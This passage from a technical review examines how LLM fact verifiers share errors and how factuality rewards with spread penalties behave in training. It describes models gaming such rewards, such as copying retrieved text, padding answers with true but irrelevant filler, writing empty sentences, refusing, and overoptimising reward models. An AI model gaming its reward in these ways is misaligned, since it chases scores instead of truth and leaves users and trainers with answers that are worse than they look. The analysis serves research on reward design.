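| Benchmark labels | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| VeriScore | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-Researcher | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

VeriScore accepted only 37% of the supported claims, because search snippets rarely contain the evidence for a technical claim. These rejections halved the precision but hardly changed the standard deviation. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly all claims, including most of the unsupported ones, which hid much of the real spread. The two verifiers differ by 0.59 in precision and 0.68 in the penalised score.

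DeepFact-Eval's result is probably somewhat inflated, because the specialists had revised the benchmark labels while reviewing its proposals. Older benchmarks also have labelling problems. When Huang and colleagues examined DeepFact-Eval's apparent errors on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, they traced many to faulty or ambiguous labels, and its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%.

### Why several verifiers may count as one

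Taking the majority verdict of several verifiers removes mistakes that differ from one verifier to the next, but not mistakes they share. Models that learned from similar text or read the same search results tend to share mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement would occur without any shared training, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the weaker ones because it marked their answers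 correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, turn such correlations into an effective number of judges. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their average vote is as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than $1/0.21$, or about 4.8. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth 1.4. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

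The effective number does not measure quality. On the same test, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten small judges, counting ties as wrong. The task was to pick the better of two responses, so the correlations could differ for checking claims.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) changed a number or a name in true statements and asked three small models to judge the results without any source. All three models accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as independent errors would predict for one kind of change, and 18.1 times as often for the other. The smaller ratio does not necessarily mean less dependence, because the highest possible ratio falls as the models miss more false claims. It is 25 if each model misses a fifth of them, but only 4 if each misses half. When Zhou and Lin supplied a trusted reference for each claim,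 the unanimous mistakes disappeared. This is a best case, since a real search may not find such a reference.

The cardiology audit shows that verifiers can make the same mistakes even when they have evidence. Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same passages that GPT-4.1-mini had seen. GPT-5.4 rejected 113 (48%) of the 235 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had wrongly flagged, but only 4% of a sample of claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted. Some of the 113 may be real errors, because the physician confirmed only the labels for hallucinations.

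Raw agreement between two verifiers is a poor way to detect this problem. If both are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will still be right together or wrong together on 82% of claims. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) therefore uses a measure that corrects for accuracy. With $c$ as the observed share of such claims and $c_0$ as the share expected by chance, the usual form is

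$$\frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

This measure is 0 when errors coincide as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always fall on the same claims. In the example, an observed share of 91% would give a value of 0.5.

### Errors that fall on the same answer

For a spread penalty, it also matters whether one verifier's mistakes fall on the same answer. Suppose all ten claims in an answer are true and the verifier wrongly rejects each with a probability of 10%. The expected precision is 0.9 however the mistakes fall. But if the mistakes on any two claims have a correlation of $r$, the expected variance within the answer is

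$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times (1-r) \times \frac{9}{10}$$

This is 0.081 if the mistakes are independent, 0.041 if $r$ is 0.5, and 0 if the verifier always gets the whole answer right or the whole answer wrong. Adding more verifiers doesn't help if they all rely on the same outdated source.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a similar correlation when one verifier judges several answers to the same prompt. It suggests that correlated errors may make whole groups of verdicts right or wrong together, although differences in difficulty between prompts could produce the same pattern.

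The audits of claims provide little evidence about how mistakes cluster within answers. Amatya and colleagues drew at most one claim from any answer, so their sample contains no evidence of clustering. Masimov and colleagues labelled all the flagged claims but only 100 of the accepted ones. Huang and colleagues came closest to measuring clustering, because they sampled about 40 claims from each report. One could use their data to compute each report's spread twice, once from a verifier's verdicts and once from the expert labels. If the two resulting penalties ranked the reports differently, much of the penalty would reflect the verifier rather than the reports.

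## What happens when models are trained on aggregate scores

Suppose one answer in a thousand gets an undeservedly high score because of a flaw in the scoring rule. An evaluator who scores one answer per question will rarely see one. But someone who generates 12,500 answers to a question and keeps the highest-scoring one will almost certainly select one of these. Training with GRPO, a common algorithm, has a similar effect. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so over many rounds, answers that exploit the flaw can become common.

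Nobody appears to have published a training run that penalised variance in scores across an answer's factual claims. The closest precedents penalise disagreement between scorers or unevenness between reasoning steps. Experiments with other factuality rewards show which loopholes models exploit.

### Reward models that disagree

A reward model predicts how much people will like an answer. If a language model trains against one for too long, the predicted rating keeps rising while the real quality starts to fall, which researchers call overoptimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent this with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. One of their rules gave each answer the reward

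$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the rating from reward model $i$, $k$ is the number of reward models and $\bar r$ is their average rating. This is the variance-penalised formula, with reward models in place of claims.

The researchers used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. When they used the penalised reward with $\lambda = 0.5$ to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, they saw no overoptimisation. With the flipped labels, final quality was about 75% higher than with a single reward model, while using the plain average of the five reward models' ratings did lead to overoptimisation. Using the lowest of the five ratings also prevented overoptimisation, without requiring a choice of $\lambda$.

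In reinforcement learning, the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not end it. Ending it also required a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its starting point. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough alongside the variance penalty, while a KL penalty on its own required a weight of 0.2 and reduced quality a good deal.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic about ensembles of reward models. They pretrained five models and built reward models from each, so that ensemble members would have less in common. One of their rules subtracted the standard deviation of the ratings from the mean. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and those with separate pretraining did best, but their members still shared some errors. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual consistency and too wordy when rewarded for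 general quality. In one example, every member gave a positive rating to a long reply that did not address the request.

A penalty on variance across reward models can't correct an error they all make. It is still better justified than a penalty on the spread of scores across claims, because reward models that rate the same answer differently can't all be right.

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest because Coste and colleagues trained a language model with only 1.4 billion parameters. Later researchers looked for ways to measure uncertainty with fewer resources. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles need extra memory and computation, and aims for an estimate that works with any single reward model.

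### Uneven reasoning steps

The mathematics method of Rezaei Ravari and colleagues is the closest to a variance penalty on claims. It marks down windows of three reasoning steps when the steps' scores are uneven. The window scores make up a process score, which supplements a separate reward for a correct final answer.

The researchers also "centre" the process scores of wrong solutions, by subtracting the average process score of all the wrong solutions to the same problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on eight solutions per problem, then repeated the training without the spread penalty and without the centring. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

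| Benchmark | Full method | No spread penalty | No centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.9 | 71.8 | 67.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 59.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.1 | 33.5 | 30.8 |
| MinervaMath | 22.1 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 9.3 | 12.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 8.3 |

Removing the spread penalty lowered accuracy on all six benchmarks, though the AIME differences are within the noise. This is the best published evidence that penalising spread within an answer can help in training. Results for a larger model with 7 billion parameters were mixed. The full method scored 81.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for a baseline trained only on final answers, but it scored 57% on AMC, compared with the baseline's 66%.

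The centring matters because a wrong solution can be very even. In one example, the problem was to maximise

$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, while the right answer is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, or about 0.81. Its steps followed neatly from the false assumption, so their scores varied little and the solution had a process score of 0.736. The average for wrong solutions to that problem was 0.643, so centring left a bonus of only 0.093.

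That bonus is small next to the reward for a correct answer. But if all eight solutions are wrong, they earn the same reward for their final answers, and the algorithm chooses which to reinforce by process score alone. A tidy solution built on a false assumption can then score highest. A long biography has no final answer to check, so a factuality reward would lack the safeguard of a correct-answer reward on every prompt.

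### Raters who disagree

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use spread to choose between finished answers without retraining the model. The spread is over different people's ratings of one whole answer. Where such ratings are unavailable, they use a reward model's scores for several rewordings of the answer. With $n$ ratings $r_i$, the value of an answer is

$$V = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta r_i}\right)$$

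where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to low ratings. The difference between the average rating and $V$ is the risk premium. Suppose three people all give one answer a 7, and give another answer 5, 8 and 9. The second has the higher average, 7.33, but with $\beta = 1$ its value is 6.03 and its risk premium 1.30, so the first answer wins.

$V$ is monotonic, meaning that raising any rating raises it. One version of DARC also subtracts $\lambda$ times the risk premium from $V$, so raising a rating can lower the score. With $\lambda = 1$, raising the second answer's 9 to a 10 lowers its score from 4.73 to 4.42.

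The most successful version shortlists the answers whose $V$ is close to the best and picks the one with the lowest standard deviation. In a test with human raters, its choices averaged 8.08, compared with 7.56 for choosing by average reward alone. Both methods chose from the same answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of the spread terms. On each method's worst tenth of prompts, the averages were 7.62 and 6.73. The gain was about 1 point on the prompts where raters disagreed most and 0.1 on those where they disagreed least.

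These are good results for a method meant to avoid answers that some people dislike. But the ratings measure satisfaction, so a popular falsehood that satisfies everyone incurs no variance penalty.

### True claims that miss the question

Factuality rewards with no spread term already have loopholes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, introduced FactGRPO, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues later tried to reproduce. For an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $n$, its reward is

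$$\frac{S}{n+1} + a\ln(1+S) + bJ$$

The second term rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise.

The judge term addresses a problem from early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Nearly all of its claims were true, but few were about Wildes.

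Chen and colleagues compared versions of the reward on Llama 3.1 8B, averaging over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the untrained model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

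The version with the highest precision and the most supported claims ranked last in GPT-4o's comparison, because the model had filled its answers with true but general statements. This problem would not have shown up in the F1@K score.

In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, the judge term did not fully stop the reward from rising with the number of true but irrelevant claims. However, such filler was at least as common in biographies from the other methods that wrote long answers, so the experiment does not show that training taught the model to add it. The reproduction also used only a tenth of the original training steps, and precision didn't improve over the untrained model.

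They also scored every method's answers with every method's reward. The reward for FLAME, which learns from pairs of answers ranked partly by precision, gave higher scores to the untrained model's answers than to FLAME's own.

### Copied and empty sentences

The clearest case of a model exploiting a factuality reward comes from systems that answer questions using retrieved passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models on the share of sentences that the passages supported. A sentence copied from a passage is nearly always supported by it, so copying is a cheap way to earn the reward. If $s_a$ is the support rate for sentences the model writes itself, $s_c$ the rate for copied ones and $\rho$ the share that it copies, the reward is

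$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

On the question set ASQA, training had these effects on Qwen3.5-9B:

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

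Plain GRPO raised the reward close to its maximum, but the share of correct short answers that appeared in the model's responses fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Each penalty limited copying, but the model produced refusals and "empty" sentences instead. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

A spread penalty would probably increase the reward for copying. Suppose the passages support 90% of the sentences a model writes itself and 98% of those it copies. In a long answer, copying every sentence instead of writing it would raise the plain average by 0.08. If the score subtracted half the standard deviation, the gain would be 0.16, because support for copied sentences is both higher on average and less varied.

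Pham and colleagues' remedy gives a sentence credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds something beyond the question, and the passages support it. The credit rises from 0 to 1 as the verifier's estimated probability of support rises from 0.5 to 1. The algorithm compares each sentence's credit with the average over all sentences in the group, rather than comparing whole answers. Under ordinary GRPO, a copied sentence benefits from being in a high-scoring answer. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72% of the copied sentences whose likelihood it changed, only slightly less than the 75.5% for well-supported sentences that the models wrote themselves.

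The tests covered four models and five question sets. At the median, the error rate for sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences of this kind rose by 46%. Human annotators found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. The models didn't copy more, refuse more or write more empty sentences on any question set. One drawback is that they also refused less when the passages didn't contain an answer, and a judge model preferred the untrained model's refusals in those cases.

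This approach prevents good sentences from masking a bad one, as a spread penalty is meant to, because the algorithm never combines the sentence scores into one number for the answer. It also gives a wholly unsupported answer no credit for being uniform, because the threshold is fixed at 0.5.

### Replacing a harmonic mean

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a customer-support agent for a referral programme to balance accuracy against completeness. The reward used precision $p$, measured against the records the agent had looked up, and coverage $c$, the share of verified claims from a human operator's reply that the agent's answer included. Rewarding precision alone produced short, evasive answers, while rewarding coverage alone led to hallucinations, including violations of the service's rules, in 77% of text answers.

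They first combined the two with F1, the harmonic mean. F1 is itself a spread-penalised average. If $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the two numbers $p$ and $c$, then

$$\frac{2pc}{p+c} = m - \frac{s^2}{m}$$

The spread here is between two measures of one answer. When coverage is low, higher precision widens the gap between them, so the penalty cancels most of the gain. With $c = 0.2$, raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the mean by 0.05 but F1 by only 0.007. Stoianov and colleagues noticed this weak incentive and replaced F1 with

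$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$$

The same improvement in precision now adds 0.044, about six times as much. A fully accurate answer that covers none of the operator's claims scores 0.3, compared with 0 under F1.

With the rest of the reward unchanged, the share of text answers with hallucinations fell from 17.2% to 12.3%, and the share of responses that met the customer's need rose from 59.1% to 60.5%. After further changes to the penalties for rule violations, the company tested the agent on live conversations. It closed 80.8% of them without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the previous bot. The test does not show how much of this improvement came from the new formula.

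### What a penalty on claims would probably encourage

The predictions below are inferences from the formulas and the experiments above, since no one has tested them directly.

A model would probably include fewer specific details that might be wrong. Suppose an answer has nine supported claims, and the reward adds 0.05 for each supported claim to encourage detail. The model could add a birth year that it is fairly sure of. If the year is wrong, the score falls by 0.10 under plain precision, by 0.25 when half the standard deviation is subtracted, and by 0.40 when all of it is ($\lambda = 1$). Adding the year therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance that it is supported exceeds 67%, 83% or 89% respectively. That caution may be appropriate for drug doses, but it would also remove many correct dates from biographies.

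Models would also be likely to pad their answers with safe truths. Filler already raises scores under plain precision, and the padding calculation for the Lindqvist biography showed that a spread penalty can increase the gain. If support scores are graded and the penalty weight is above the limits for monotonicity, a model could even raise its score by making its best-supported claim vaguer.

On subjects the model knows little about, the penalty could reward uniformity itself. Suppose it writes eight answers about an obscure person, with ten claims each. Two answers have no true claims, two have one, two have two and two have three. GRPO compares each score with the group's average:

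| True claims | Precision | Difference from group average | Penalised score, $\lambda = 1$ | Difference from group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.00 | +0.14 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.30 | +0.15 | −0.16 | −0.02 |

Under the penalised score, GRPO would reinforce only the two wholly false answers. The usual version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which raises their advantage from 0.14 to 1.7. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the wholly false answers would score almost exactly the group's average, so training would barely discourage them.

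The penalty could also train a model to commit to a guess when it is uncertain. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to Rory Byrne being an engineer or an architect, and has enough information to write about either career. If it writes five claims about each, half of them will be true. If it writes ten claims about one career, they will be all true or all false. Expected precision is 0.5 either way. But if the score subtracts half the standard deviation, the expected score is 0.25 for the mixed answer and 0.5 for the single-career answer, so training would favour single-career answers. Subtracting the variance with $\lambda = 1$ gives the same two expected scores, even though that rule always ranks a more accurate answer higher.
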